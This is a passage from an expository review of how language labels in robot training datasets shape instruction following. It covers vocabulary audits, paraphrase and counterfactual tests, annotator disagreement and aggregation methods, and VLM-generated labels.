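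An encoder mends splits by treating words as similar, but this can also create a merge. Wray and Damen looked at Word2Vec, an early method that represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it. When trained on Wikipedia, it gives "push" and "pull" very similar numbers although they are opposites. An agent with this encoder might confuse the two even if its describers never did. Newer encoders read whole sentences, but Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues note in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) that sentence representations still often handle opposites and word order poorly.

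### The language in robot datasets

Wanna and colleagues audited the text that researchers use to train and test VLAs. The table lists the five VLA datasets they audited, followed by two robotics datasets built with more attention to language. ALFRED contains step-by-step household instructions, and SCOUT contains conversations between people and a robot.

| Dataset | Different sentences | Share of all sentences | Different words |
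|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |
| SCOUT | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 |

In every VLA dataset, fewer than 2% of the sentences are unique. Researchers often record many attempts at the same task, and each attempt that reuses a sentence lowers the percentage. This repetition helps a robot learn the movement, so the counts of different sentences and words are more informative than the percentage. Language Table has about 220 times as many different sentences as RT-1, although both percentages are tiny.

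RT-1's 49 words include only six verbs: pick, place, move, open, close and knock. None of the words describes force, speed or care, and "not", "if" and "without" are missing. A describer limited to this vocabulary could not tell an agent that it had pushed a bottle instead of lifting it. Wanna and colleagues studied the text but not the recorded movements, so their counts don't measure how often the robots' movements differed in ways the words can't express.

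Complex requests are rare in the other datasets as well. Fewer than 2% of sentences contain a negation or a condition, and according to the paper's introduction, fewer than 1% contain a negation. Instructions with several steps are common, so a robot trained on these datasets gets plenty of practice with "pick up the apple and place it on the board", but little with "give me the apple that is not rotten".

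The datasets also tie verbs to particular objects. In RT-1, the robot often "picks" a banana but never "moves" one, and it mostly "knocks" things shaped like cans, though it could also knock over an upright sponge. Across the datasets, most objects appear with fewer than ten verbs. If the robot is always told to pick when a banana is in view, it can succeed without learning what "pick" means. Wanna and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn to ignore the instruction.

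The audit sorts datasets by style of language, without separating words given before the robot acted from words written afterwards. In SCOUT, people directed a robot as it worked, so the words came first. TacoPlay records unstructured play, which suggests that its labels were written afterwards. Other VLA datasets come from scripted demonstrations or from people steering the robot, where a small vocabulary may reflect a fixed list of tasks rather than describers' habits. The audit is therefore good evidence that many robots learn from little language, but only indirect evidence of what people say when they describe a robot's actions.

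Wanna and colleagues present their results as a description of the data. They trained no models, so the results don't show that narrow wording makes robots fail. They also say that the earlier research they review doesn't isolate the effect of linguistic diversity on VLA performance.

### Requests in other words

A *paraphrase test* gives a trained robot the same task in different words to check whether its language encoder corrects for split labels, including splits between the words in its training data and its users' words. But a robot can also pass by ignoring its instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), rewording the instructions made little difference to VLAs' success, while small changes to conditions such as the camera's position could lower it from 95% to below 30%. Further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

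In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions reduced the success rate of ACT, a model that imitates demonstrations, by less than 1%. The VLA π0.5 lost 19% of its success on tasks with one arm. Other changes to the instruction also had little effect on ACT, so the researchers suspect that it ignores language.

The paper gives two figures for how much of its success π0.5 lost on two-armed tasks when instructions were paraphrased, 24.0% and 63.6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The higher figure comes from a set of results in which π0.5 lost 72.2% of its success with no instruction, 87.8% with an instruction for another task and 91.2% with random English words. If those results are right, paraphrasing an instruction did almost as much damage as removing it.

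The largest set of results concerns LIBERO-Para, a collection of paraphrased instructions for tasks from LIBERO. *CoBoVLA* (2026) compares several models' success with the standard instructions and with the paraphrases:

| Model | Standard instructions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| CoBoVLA | 91.4% | 81.1% |

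Models that succeeded in 97% to 99% of attempts with the standard instructions fell to between 46% and 76% with LIBERO-Para's paraphrases. These drops are much larger than in *LIBERO-Plus*, even though both tests build on LIBERO. One likely reason is that the LIBERO-Para tasks share a scene, so a model needs the instructions to know which task to do and could not score 97% by ignoring them.

Several of these models contain large pretrained language models, which handle ordinary synonyms in text well. The results therefore suggest that recognizing synonyms isn't enough if the part of the robot that controls movement has adapted to one particular phrase. CoBoVLA, which processes language separately from controlling movement, lost only 10.3 percentage points despite being much smaller than the others. The comparison isn't exact, because its developers tested it under their own protocol and took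 the other scores from earlier reports.

Narrow training data may be to blame, since LIBERO has only 112 sentences, but none of these tests varied the training sentences while keeping the rest of the training the same. They also provide little evidence about merged labels. A test for merges would give the robot two requests that the training sentences did not distinguish, such as "push the block" and "lift the block", and check whether its movement changed.

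### When the requester talks differently

Describers may also talk differently from their users. When they do, even careful describers who agree with one another can be inconsistent in the sense of Theorem 1.

Furnas and colleagues offer some reason for optimism. Their participants' descriptions changed only slightly depending on whether the intended reader was a person or a computer, or an expert or novice cook. But everyone in these experiments was trying to identify something for a reader, not narrate a past event.

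Requesters can differ in the words they use. *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) compared a passenger's directions to a driver with those of Google Maps, which ran on the same drives with its sound muted. The passenger and the app both gave directions for 87 manoeuvres, and the table shows how often they used each kind of reference.

| Kind of reference | Passenger | Google Maps |
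|---|---|---|
| Name of the road | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| Distance | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed object, such as a stop sign | 52.9% | 67.8% |
| "Here" or "now" | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Continuing along the road | 36.8% | 1.1% |

The passenger named the road for one of the 87 manoeuvres, while the app named it for 81. A car trained only on the app's directions would get almost no practice with "right here", which the passenger used often. To follow "right here", the car has to work out which turning the passenger means from the scene and when the passenger says it, whereas following a road name requires a map or a street sign.

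Navigation apps also have their own vocabularies. Of 170 manoeuvres that Waze, Apple Maps and Google Maps all announced, Waze gave a distance for 79%, while the other two each gave one for 48%. Waze mentioned fixed objects for 38%, and the others did so for about two thirds.

This study included only one passenger in one city. More importantly, both the passenger and the app spoke before the car turned, so the 87 manoeuvres show a gap between two kinds of requester. They only suggest that a similar gap may exist between describers and requesters.

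### A label written afterwards

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also ask what changes when the words come after the action. Their starting point is that a label written later can't have caused the action. If an annotator wrote "turn left" under a video of a right turn, the car in the video would still have turned right. They express this as

P(A | do(L′ = ℓ′), S) = P(A | S)

where A is the action, S is the situation beforehand and L′ is the later label. The term "do" means that somebody sets the label to ℓ′ instead of letting the annotator choose it. Setting the label makes no difference to the action. Yet the label an annotator chooses usually does predict the action, because the annotator has seen it:

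P(A | L′ = ℓ′, S) ≠ P(A | S)

Telling a driver beforehand to turn right can influence them, but a recording doesn't show how much, because they may have planned to turn right anyway.

The argument concerns how the recordings came about, not what a model can learn from them. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer say that labels written afterwards can provide meaningful goals, and that a model trained on them may still respond to later instructions. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this, since ADEL learned from descriptions alone to follow requests, although the describer was simulated.

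The model may learn to predict the action without reading the label. In a recorded drive, for example, the car may already be slowing down in the right-turn lane, which is enough to predict the turn. The same can happen with an earlier instruction if the driver obeyed it. ADEL is less prone to this problem because its exploratory policy ignores the request and can try several actions from the same starting point, so the scene alone doesn't reveal which action comes next. A recording of a car approaching a junction shows only one outcome, unless a person or another model supplies labels for the turns the driver didn't take.

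Later labels differ from requests in two practical ways. An annotator knows how the manoeuvre ended and may mention something that came into view only after the turn, which wouldn't help a car still approaching it. A later label also wasn't spoken at any particular moment during the manoeuvre, whereas the passenger's first instruction came a median of 22.8 seconds before the manoeuvre ended. If a training program attached each label to the start of the turn, the car might learn to turn as soon as it heard the words.

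### Testing whether the words change the action

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested whether driving models use their instructions by comparing four VLAs before and after further training on drives guided by Google Maps. The training reduced the error in the predicted path by 23% to 59% on the drives with a passenger. However, most of the improvement remained when they removed the passenger's instructions, so it did not necessarily come from using them.

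A *counterfactual test* measures more directly whether the models follow instructions. The researchers used 321 approaches to junctions where the car could legally go more than one way. They froze the camera images and the car's recent movements at set distances from the stop line, then asked each model for every legal manoeuvre in turn. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the request when it differed from what the driver had done. The brackets show the percentage-point gain over giving no instruction.

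| Model | 15 metres away | 5 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% (+8) | 10% (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, after training on app drives | 55% (+31) | 25% (+18) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% (+19) | 34% (+21) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command code | 78% (+54) | 89% (+77) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29% (0) | 27% (0) |

Impromptu VLA wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it is a check that the test doesn't reward guessing. Training on app drives clearly made Alpamayo 2 Super more responsive to words, although removing the passenger's instructions had barely changed its average error. Much of each drive has no turns, so an average over the whole drive can hide how a model behaves at a junction.

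Qwen-Drive's results resemble a split label. The model accepts either a sentence or a fixed code for each manoeuvre, and it followed the codes much more reliably. It could evidently plan a turn, but the sentence often failed to trigger it, as with the negative requests that Li and colleagues gave to π0.5.

Whether the car appeared to have been moving also affected how well the model followed requests. At the stop line, the trained Alpamayo 2 Super matched only 4% of the alternative requests, a gain of 3 points. When the researchers made the car appear to have been standing still, the gain rose to 15 points. They changed the images and the movement history together, so the result doesn't show which of the two had limited the model. Each test used a single moment from a recording, so the model couldn't act on its new plan and see the consequences.

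None of these experiments compares earlier instructions with later descriptions. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have asked four people to label the same drives afterwards, but they have not yet reported how much the four agree, how their words differ from the passenger's, or what a model learns from them. The planned training comparison would start with identical models and use the same videos, changing only the source and timing of the language. One group would receive no instructions. If models trained on the later labels drove well but failed the counterfactual test, while models trained on the earlier instructions passed it, that would be direct evidence that writing the words afterwards weakens what a model learns from them.

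## What happens when describers disagree with one another?

Suppose three people watch the robot put the cup on the shelf and nudge the vase on the way. Their descriptions can differ in four ways:

- One person makes a *slip* and writes that the robot put the cup on the table.
- They choose different things to mention, so one writes about the vase and the others don't.
- They write at different levels of detail. One writes "tidied up", and another lists every object the robot moved.
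- They divide the activity differently. One treats reaching for the cup and lifting it as a single action, and another treats them as two.

Of the four cases, only the slip puts a false sentence into the training data. In the other three, every sentence can be true, so a method that looks for the one correct description must discard true ones.

### How much people disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

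κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*RoboGaze* (2026) tests software for finding faults in computer-generated clips of robots. Two trained annotators independently watched each of 914 clips and recorded every visible failure, such as a hand passing through a cup. Their agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.74 on whether a clip contained any failure. About 77% of the clips contained one, so this corresponds to agreement on roughly 91% of clips.

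The annotators agreed more about some kinds of failure than others. Agreement (κ) was 0.81 for failures to follow the instruction, such as moving the wrong object, but 0.63 for physically implausible events. It also fell from 0.77 on clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 on clips of over 80 seconds. These annotators were told to report everything that went wrong. People who write one sentence about a robot can choose what to report, so they probably agree less.

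Slips are harder to count, because somebody has to establish what happened. The *RoboGaze* annotators marked 73 events as fitting none of the 30 listed types of failure. Senior reviewers found that the written rules covered 52 of these, and that nine others were normal behaviour or an annotator's error. These 61 slips equal about 3% of the failures in the final data, not counting any that nobody flagged. Volunteers' data can be much worse. *MolmoAct2* (2026) gives "lerobot_test" and "Test run" as examples of task labels in a crowd-sourced collection of robot recordings.

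Describers vary in how much detail they give, even when they all have the same instructions. In *TRECVID 2019* (2020), an evaluation of video software, ten annotators wrote one-sentence descriptions, five per video. The briefest annotator averaged 12.83 words per sentence and the wordiest 22.07. The annotators still expected others to write much the same as they did, with an average rating of 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 3.

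People also agree less when they have to be more specific. Three senior annotators labelled 180 of the *RoboGaze* clips, and κ was 0.76 for whether there was a failure, 0.68 for which of six broad kinds it was, and 0.58 for its exact type. In *Models See Hallucinations* (2023), three people looked for factual errors in model-written video captions. Their agreement, on a measure similar to κ, was 0.741 for whole paragraphs, 0.647 for sentences and 0.564 for single words. Descriptions are therefore likely to be more consistent for an agent that learns only broad requests than for one that has to learn how to do a task.

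Route descriptions vary in the same ways, as the office 359 example showed, though one example can't measure how much.

### Where one action ends and the next begins

In 1973, the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard way to study how people divide activity. Observers watch a film and press a button whenever they think one natural and meaningful unit has ended and another has begun. Researchers still use this task, for example with videos of tai chi and dumpling-making in *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*. According to *event segmentation theory*, which *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* summarises, people constantly predict what will happen next and perceive a boundary when those predictions start to fail.

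To measure agreement, researchers typically divide the film into one-second intervals and correlate each person's presses with the share of the group that pressed in each interval. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes this method, including a rescaling that adjusts for people who press unusually often or rarely. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries*, agreement was 0.73 among 14 younger adults and 0.69 among 14 older ones. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* reports agreement of 0.64 and 0.61 for animated maps under two sets of conditions, but the number of presses per map varied widely, with a mean of 11.0 and a standard deviation of 9.7.

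Some of that variation comes from the level of detail people choose. In *IBES*, a study of how to write instructions, people looking for large units divided a video about a pump into 6.1 segments on average, and people looking for small units divided it into 18.1. The boundaries of large and small units tend to coincide, as *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* notes, so someone who marks six segments has mostly skipped boundaries that others mark rather than put them elsewhere. "Make tea" and "fill the kettle, boil the water, pour it" can describe the same recording without contradiction.

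Video datasets often report how much two people's segments overlap, calculated as the time both marked divided by the time either marked. The average overlap was 70.2% for everyday web videos in *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017) and 61% for failures in the *RoboGaze* clips. *ENIGMA-360* (2026) reported 89.9% for videos of industrial work.

Annotators rarely place identical boundaries, even in clearly divided videos. In *MEV*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three annotators split videos into events, and kept only videos whose structure people could agree on. The annotators' times still needed reconciling in 97.7% of these. Zhu and colleagues observe that disagreement often arises because one annotator prefers finer divisions. They accept a boundary only if at least two of the three annotators place it within half a second of each other, so they drop finer divisions that only one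 annotator marks. A robot trained on such data would not learn the names of some small movements.

In Wei, Wang and colleagues' *RoboAtom* (2026), annotators divided a few recordings of each robot task into named actions, and a program copied the divisions to other recordings of the same task. When the annotators' divisions were consistent, 80.5% of the recordings the researchers checked had every action correctly named and timed, compared with 57.4% when they were inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency arose because annotators interpreted the same recording differently, and some came from real differences in how robots performed the task, so disagreement may not account for the whole gap. The figures measure the quality of the labels, not what a robot learned from them.

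People can agree on where a segment starts and ends but disagree on what to call it, or the reverse. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a reader divided the same ancient myths into labelled segments several times. For one myth, κ between the reader's own attempts was 0.73 for the boundaries and 0.29 for the labels. The annotators in *TutorTrace* (2026), who labelled recordings of people learning to program, generally agreed on the behaviour but placed its boundaries 2.3 seconds apart on average. A short list of familiar behaviours probably makes naming easier.

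In Nguyen and colleagues' protocol, each description covers a whole execution, so boundaries matter only if someone cuts long recordings into shorter ones. A cut misplaced by two seconds could then pair the end of one grasp with the description of the next movement.

### When mistakes cancel out

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019), an early experiment with hindsight relabelling, tested how many relabelling errors an agent can tolerate. The researchers trained an agent to fetch one of ten objects in a simulated room. Each request gave the object's size, shade, colour and type, as in "fetch a tiny light blue ball". When the agent failed, a program relabelled the attempt with a request that matched what the agent had done. The researchers then made this program unreliable by giving each of the four attributes a fixed chance of changing to a wrong value.

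When each attribute had a 50% chance of being wrong, only one relabelled request in 16 was entirely correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect labels. When the chance was 80%, about one in 625 was entirely correct, and the agent still did better than one without relabelling. These results are averages over five runs.

Such errors can cancel out with enough examples. Suppose there are six equally common colours, and a wrong colour is equally likely to be any of the other five. At 50% noise, "blue" describes a blue object 50% of the time and an object of each other colour 10% of the time. About 11 examples are enough to put blue ahead of any one other colour by two standard deviations. At 80% noise, those figures are 20% and 16%, and reaching the same margin takes about 900 examples.

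Whether that lead is enough depends on how the agent learns. Cideron and colleagues used a method that favours the action with the highest expected reward, so even a small lead can produce the right choice. ADEL reproduces the proportions in its data. Under the same assumptions, at 50% noise, an agent trained with ADEL and asked for a blue object would fetch one only half the time, however many descriptions it had learned from.

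The task also had some redundancy, since an average of 1.7 attributes was enough to distinguish an object from the others in the room. At 50% noise, 69% of relabelled requests had at least two correct attributes, so many still mostly described the right object. At 80% noise, that share was 18%. Cideron and colleagues doubt that redundancy explains everything, because the agent didn't know which attributes were wrong, and any two objects shared at least one attribute 70% of the time. Descriptions of side effects usually have less redundancy. If "nudge the vase" is the only phrase that distinguishes two executions, the rest of the sentence can't compensate for an error in it.

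The agent had another source of correction that ADEL lacks, a true reward whenever it fetched the object named in the original request. Some of the benefit at 80% noise may also have come from learning that picking things up can earn a reward, whatever the words.

Consistent errors do not cancel out. Suppose the program called 80% of blue objects green and 80% of green objects blue. Its error rate for those colours would be the same as in the noisiest condition, but "green" would usually describe a blue object. More data would only strengthen the wrong association, and ten describers who shared the same confusion would do no better than one. The experiment also tested only wrong words, not omissions, since every relabelled request still mentioned all four attributes.

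In a more recent robot study, *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) used less random errors. They gave 30% of simulated recordings the instruction for a different task, concentrating the errors among similar recordings. Using a program to remove recordings whose labels looked wrong before training raised success from 58.7% to 77.5% on tasks where the robot needed the instruction to know what to do.

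On another set, where the scene often suggested the task, robots succeeded about as often with the wrong labels left in (86.2%) as without them (83.2%). But when the researchers asked for a different object from the one the scene suggested, robots succeeded 15.0% of the time with the wrong labels and 30.9% without them. Wrong labels can therefore weaken the link between words and actions even if the usual success rate barely changes.

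Holk and colleagues assume that most labels are right, so their program checks for errors by comparing each label with the labels of similar recordings. If nine in ten describers leave out a nudge, such a program could flag the one description that mentions it.

### Combining several descriptions

When several people describe each execution, a training program can keep everything that anyone mentions (the union) or only what most of them mention (the majority). The figures below are calculations for the cup-and-vase example, not results from an experiment. They use two invented rates: each describer independently mentions a nudge with probability 0.1 when it happens, and wrongly reports one after 1% of careful attempts.

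| Rule | Real nudges recorded | Careful attempts recorded as nudges |
|---|---|---|
| One describer | 10% | 1% |
| Three describers, anyone mentions it | 27% | 3% |
| Three describers, a majority mentions it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 26 describers, anyone mentions it | 94% | 23% |
| 26 describers, at least two mention it | 75% | 2.8% |

Taking the union of k describers' descriptions raises the mention rate from m to 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. A majority vote among three describers lowers it to 3m²(1 − m) + m³ when m is below one half. Adding describers to the vote lowers the rate further, and five of them would record only 0.9% of nudges. A majority vote is useful for removing slips, which are usually one person's mistake, but it also removes true details that few describers mention.

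Ignoring false reports, taking the union of three descriptions would lower the share of nudges after one round of training from 42% to 37%, while taking the majority would raise it to 44%. Getting the share below 5% requires a mention rate above about 93%, which takes 26 describers. With that many describers, false reports are a serious problem for the union, because any one person can make one. Requiring two mentions removes most of the false reports but misses a quarter of the nudges.

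All of this assumes that describers miss nudges independently. If they all miss a nudge for the same reason, adding more describers doesn't help. For example, if the robot's arm hides the vase in a video, ten people who watch it will all fail to mention the nudge.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the camera shows only half of the nudges, and each describer mentions a visible one with probability 0.2. The overall mention rate is still 0.1. Three describers together record 24% of nudges, close to the 27% for independent describers, but adding more describers can't raise the figure above 50%, a limit that a small trial could easily miss.

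Research on omissions suggests that describers' omissions are likely to have shared causes. The adults in the instrument experiment tended to leave out the same ordinary instruments, and the observers who missed the gorilla were all busy with the same kind of task. High agreement between describers is therefore no evidence that they have mentioned everything, since all three could leave out the vase and still agree perfectly.

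### Estimating who is reliable

A vote counts everyone equally. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that instead estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error. In the *Dawid–Skene model*, every event i has one true category zᵢ, which nobody observes directly. Annotator j has a table of probabilities θⱼ(k, l), each giving the chance that they choose label l when the true category is k. The probability of category k, given everyone's labels for the event, is

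P(zᵢ = k | labels) ∝ π_k · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ)

where π_k is how common category k is, lᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j chose, and Π multiplies the terms for all annotators. Since neither the true categories nor the tables are known, an algorithm estimates them together:

1. Guess each event's category, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how common each category is and how often each annotator confuses one with another.
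3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each category for each event.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The model can in principle handle describers who say little but are usually right. If it had the correct rates for the cup and the vase, and nudges occurred in 4 of every 9 attempts, it would put the probability of a nudge at 87% when one of three describers mentioned it. If none did, the probability would fall only slightly, from the base rate of 44% to 38%. A majority vote would record no nudge in either case.

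Learning those rates from the descriptions is harder. If the algorithm starts from a majority vote, it initially misclassifies nearly every nudge, and the later steps may not correct this. The model also multiplies the describers' probabilities as if their errors were independent. With 26 silent describers, it would put the probability of a nudge at 6%. If all 26 were silent for the same reason, the correct probability would be 42%, the same as for one silent describer.

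Free text also violates the assumption that each event has exactly one right label from a fixed list. "Put the cup on the shelf" and "nudged the vase" can both be true of the same event, but the model would treat one of them as an error. With the 127,370 different sentences in Language Table, each describer's table would also have about 16 billion entries, which would be impossible to fill.

Measures of agreement have the same problem. In *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations* (2026), three annotators independently wrote down a robot's high-level action in 200 samples. The researchers considered multi-annotator kappa unsuitable for open-ended answers, so they compared the sentences with a language encoder and found an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Yet 41.25% of samples in the dataset needed adjudication. Similarity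 is also a poor measure of omissions, because "put the cup on the shelf" closely resembles a sentence that also mentions a nudge.

One workaround is to turn each description into answers to separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cup reached the shelf and whether the vase moved. A Dawid–Skene model for each question would then allow both sentences to be true. It could treat silence about the vase as weak evidence, whereas IMAGINE treats silence as a denial. But somebody has to include a question about the vase, and they may not think to if no describer has ever mentioned it.

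### Learning each describer's habits

Another approach gives the model each describer's identity instead of averaging all describers into one distribution. An *annotator-conditioned* model learns a separate distribution Pⱼ(d|e) for each describer j, or a policy π_θ(a|s,d,j) that takes j as an input along with the description. The model can share most of its parameters between describers and learn only a short list of numbers for each one.

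Suppose one describer uses "move the block" only for pushes and another uses it only for lifts, and the first writes 60% of the examples of that sentence while the second writes the rest. An agent that ignores who is speaking will push 60% of the time, whichever describer gives the instruction. Knowing who is speaking would let it do what that describer means.

Telling the agent who wrote each description could also help with side effects. Suppose three people each describe a third of the attempts, and only one of them mentions nudges, but does so every time. An agent trained on all the descriptions without knowing who wrote them nudges the vase in 35% of its responses to the plain request. If it instead responds as though the thorough describer had made the request, it never nudges the vase, because that person never gave a plain description of an attempt that included a nudge. This is again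 a calculation, and it assumes that the agent fits the data exactly and that the engineers know whom to trust.

This approach has drawbacks. Each describer supplies only part of the data, so the agent may see too few examples of their rarer words. The person who makes a request may never have described anything, so the agent has to guess which describer's habits are closest to theirs. And if all the describers leave out the same effect, knowing who wrote each description doesn't supply the missing information.

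### Keeping the disagreement and acting on one reading

Disagreement can carry information about the event itself, which is a good reason to keep it in the data instead of resolving it before training. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, the boundaries that more people marked were also rated stronger by a separate group. A training program that records only whether a boundary exists loses this information about strength.

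Several true descriptions together also cover more of what happened than one does. For *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of videos from head-mounted cameras, the researchers collected two independent narrations of every clip, both to improve coverage and to allow for errors. Pairing a coarse description with a detailed one can teach an agent to follow both kinds of request. When people disagree because the video doesn't show clearly what happened, an honest label marks the uncertainty. Three of the 30 types in *RoboGaze* are for such cases.

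One objection to preserving describers' disagreements is that an agent has to act on one reading. If "move the block" could mean pushing it or lifting it, the robot still has to do one or the other. Disagreements can also come from mistakes, which an agent will repeat if it preserves them.

Training data can keep several descriptions of the same behavior even though the agent must eventually choose one action. The agent can keep several readings until somebody makes a request, and then choose the action that does best across them. If 60% of people mean a push but would also accept a lift, and the other 40% insist on a lift, the robot should lift the block, which satisfies everyone. A majority vote on the meaning would have chosen the push and satisfied only 60%. If it is unclear whether "put the cup on the shelf" allows nudging the vase, leaving the vase alone satisfies both readings. When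 no action satisfies enough of the readings, the agent can ask what the person meant.

This works only if the training data keep the descriptions separate and record who wrote each one, and if someone has established which actions people would accept. When describers disagree because one of them made a mistake, a vote or an estimate of reliability is still better, since no requester would want the agent to follow the mistaken reading.

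## Do AI describers avoid the biases of human ones?

The describer is increasingly a VLM or language model. It receives the record of a finished execution, such as video frames or a log of clicks, and writes an instruction that the execution satisfies. A filter may then discard doubtful instructions, and the remaining pairs of instructions and executions serve as training data.

In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, the model now supplies the describer distribution P_T(d|e). A frozen model with a fixed prompt meets one requirement of their protocol better than people do, because its distribution doesn't drift during training. But the distribution also depends on which frames engineers show the model, what they ask in the prompt, and which answers they filter out. Any of these choices can lower the mention rate m of an effect, even to zero.

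### What the model sees and what the prompt asks

An AI describer's output depends heavily on its input, as an early system called DIAL shows. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) had people describe 2,800 of 80,000 recordings of a robot arm in a kitchen. They trained CLIP further on these examples, then used it to pick descriptions for the whole collection from a list of 18,719 sentences written by the same people and by the language model GPT-3.

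Both the people and CLIP saw only the first and last frames of each recording. A vase that wobbles and settles back into place looks the same in those frames as a vase that nobody touched, so m for the wobble is zero however attentive the describer is. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't capture how the robot carried out a task.

DIAL's filter could also remove whole behaviours from the data. CLIP divided its probability among all the sentences on the list, and the most successful version kept only those with at least 20%. If ten sentences describe a behaviour equally well, each gets at most 10% and the behaviour receives no description, whereas a split label normally just slows learning. This effect follows from the formula, but the experiments didn't test it.

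The prompt matters just as much. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, used the VLM Flamingo to label the last image of about 10,000 attempts in which a simulated agent lifted one of five objects in one of five colours. They labelled the same attempts twice, first asking "What is this object?" and then "What color is this object?" An agent trained on the first set of labels followed 83.0% of requests that named an object, and one trained on the second followed 80.6% of requests that named a colour, where chance was about 20%. Since the attempts were the same, the wording of the question determined which skill the agent learned. Neither question would have produced labels that describe how to grip the object.

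### How accurate the labels need to be

DIAL's robot followed 42.5% of new instructions without any labels from CLIP. Adding 38,516 labels, about 69% of them accurate, raised this to 60.0%. Adding 800,000 labels, 57% of them accurate, lowered it to 35.0%. Each figure comes from only 80 trials, and the versions differ in both the number and the accuracy of their labels, but having more labels evidently didn't make up for their lower accuracy.

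The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. In an experiment with ten objects, Sumers and colleagues found that Flamingo gave the right name in 54.7% of labels when it received only the question, and in 77.2% when it also received examples of correct answers. Yet the agent trained on the more accurate labels succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the other agent.

Without examples, Flamingo's wrong answers were often words that no later request used, so they did little harm. With examples, it tended to guess one of the other nine objects, which taught the agent to lift the wrong one. Discarding the half of the labels in which Flamingo was least confident raised success to 78.6% for the agent trained on labels made with examples, but only to 66.1% for the agent trained on labels made without them. Pushing a model to answer in the expected words can therefore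 make the agent worse unless a filter removes the model's guesses.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, labelled a large collection of robot navigation recordings that had no descriptions. Their method has four steps:

1. The VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at a series of images from a recording and describes the objects and structures, and where they are relative to one another and to the robot.
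2. It rewrites these descriptions as instructions that could have led to the recording.
3. A program uses the robot's movements to give each stretch one of six simple commands, such as "turn left" or "stop". The VLM then removes instructions that contradict the commands.
4. Where one stretch ends and another begins, the VLM proposes *counterfactual* instructions for something else the robot could have done. A small model trained on the simple commands generates the matching movements.

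The third step and other filtering reduced 320,000 labels to 65,000. Comparing an instruction with the simple commands can catch a label that gives the wrong turn, but not one that omits how close the robot came to a wall.

Eleven people then checked 440 labels and judged about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones to be accurate. Gemini was good at recognising landmarks and describing the robot's motion, but often got the relation between them wrong. For example, it wrote "Move along the pathway toward the building" for a robot that had left the path. The typical error in the counterfactual labels was a generated movement that would probably have caused a collision. The judges didn't check whether labels were complete, so we can't estimate omissions from these percentages.

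Instruction following improved in spite of the errors. The table compares two otherwise identical robot models on 27 instructions, with five trials of each.

| Kind of instruction | Hindsight and counterfactual labels | Hindsight labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Move to a place relative to something | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
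| All | 68 of 135 (50%) | 23 of 135 (17%) |

These figures are sums of the individual trials. They give a gain of 33 percentage points, but the paper's text reports 27%. The small gain in the third row comes from two instructions about which side of a pillar to move to. The model with only hindsight labels succeeded in all ten trials of those instructions, and the other model succeeded in two.

Since both models learned from hindsight labels, the gain came from the counterfactual ones. With hindsight labels alone, the robot largely ignored its instructions and fell back on generic movements. Glossop and colleagues explain this with an inequality:

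I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o)

The left side is the information that an instruction ℓ gives about the action a when the robot already has the observation o. On the right, ℓᵃ is the simple command, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If every recording at a junction turns right, the command can be predicted from the image alone, and the right side is zero. Adding an equal number of left turns with their own instructions raises it to one bit. If 10% of the instructions then name the wrong turn, it falls to 0.53 bits, so imperfect labels can still give the robot a reason to use its instructions. The researchers present this as a conceptual model and call its link to their method heuristic.

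By the same reasoning, if the robot scrapes the wall in half of the recordings and no instruction mentions it, counterfactual labels alone carry no information about scraping, however many turns they distinguish.

### From a failed attempt to a shared description

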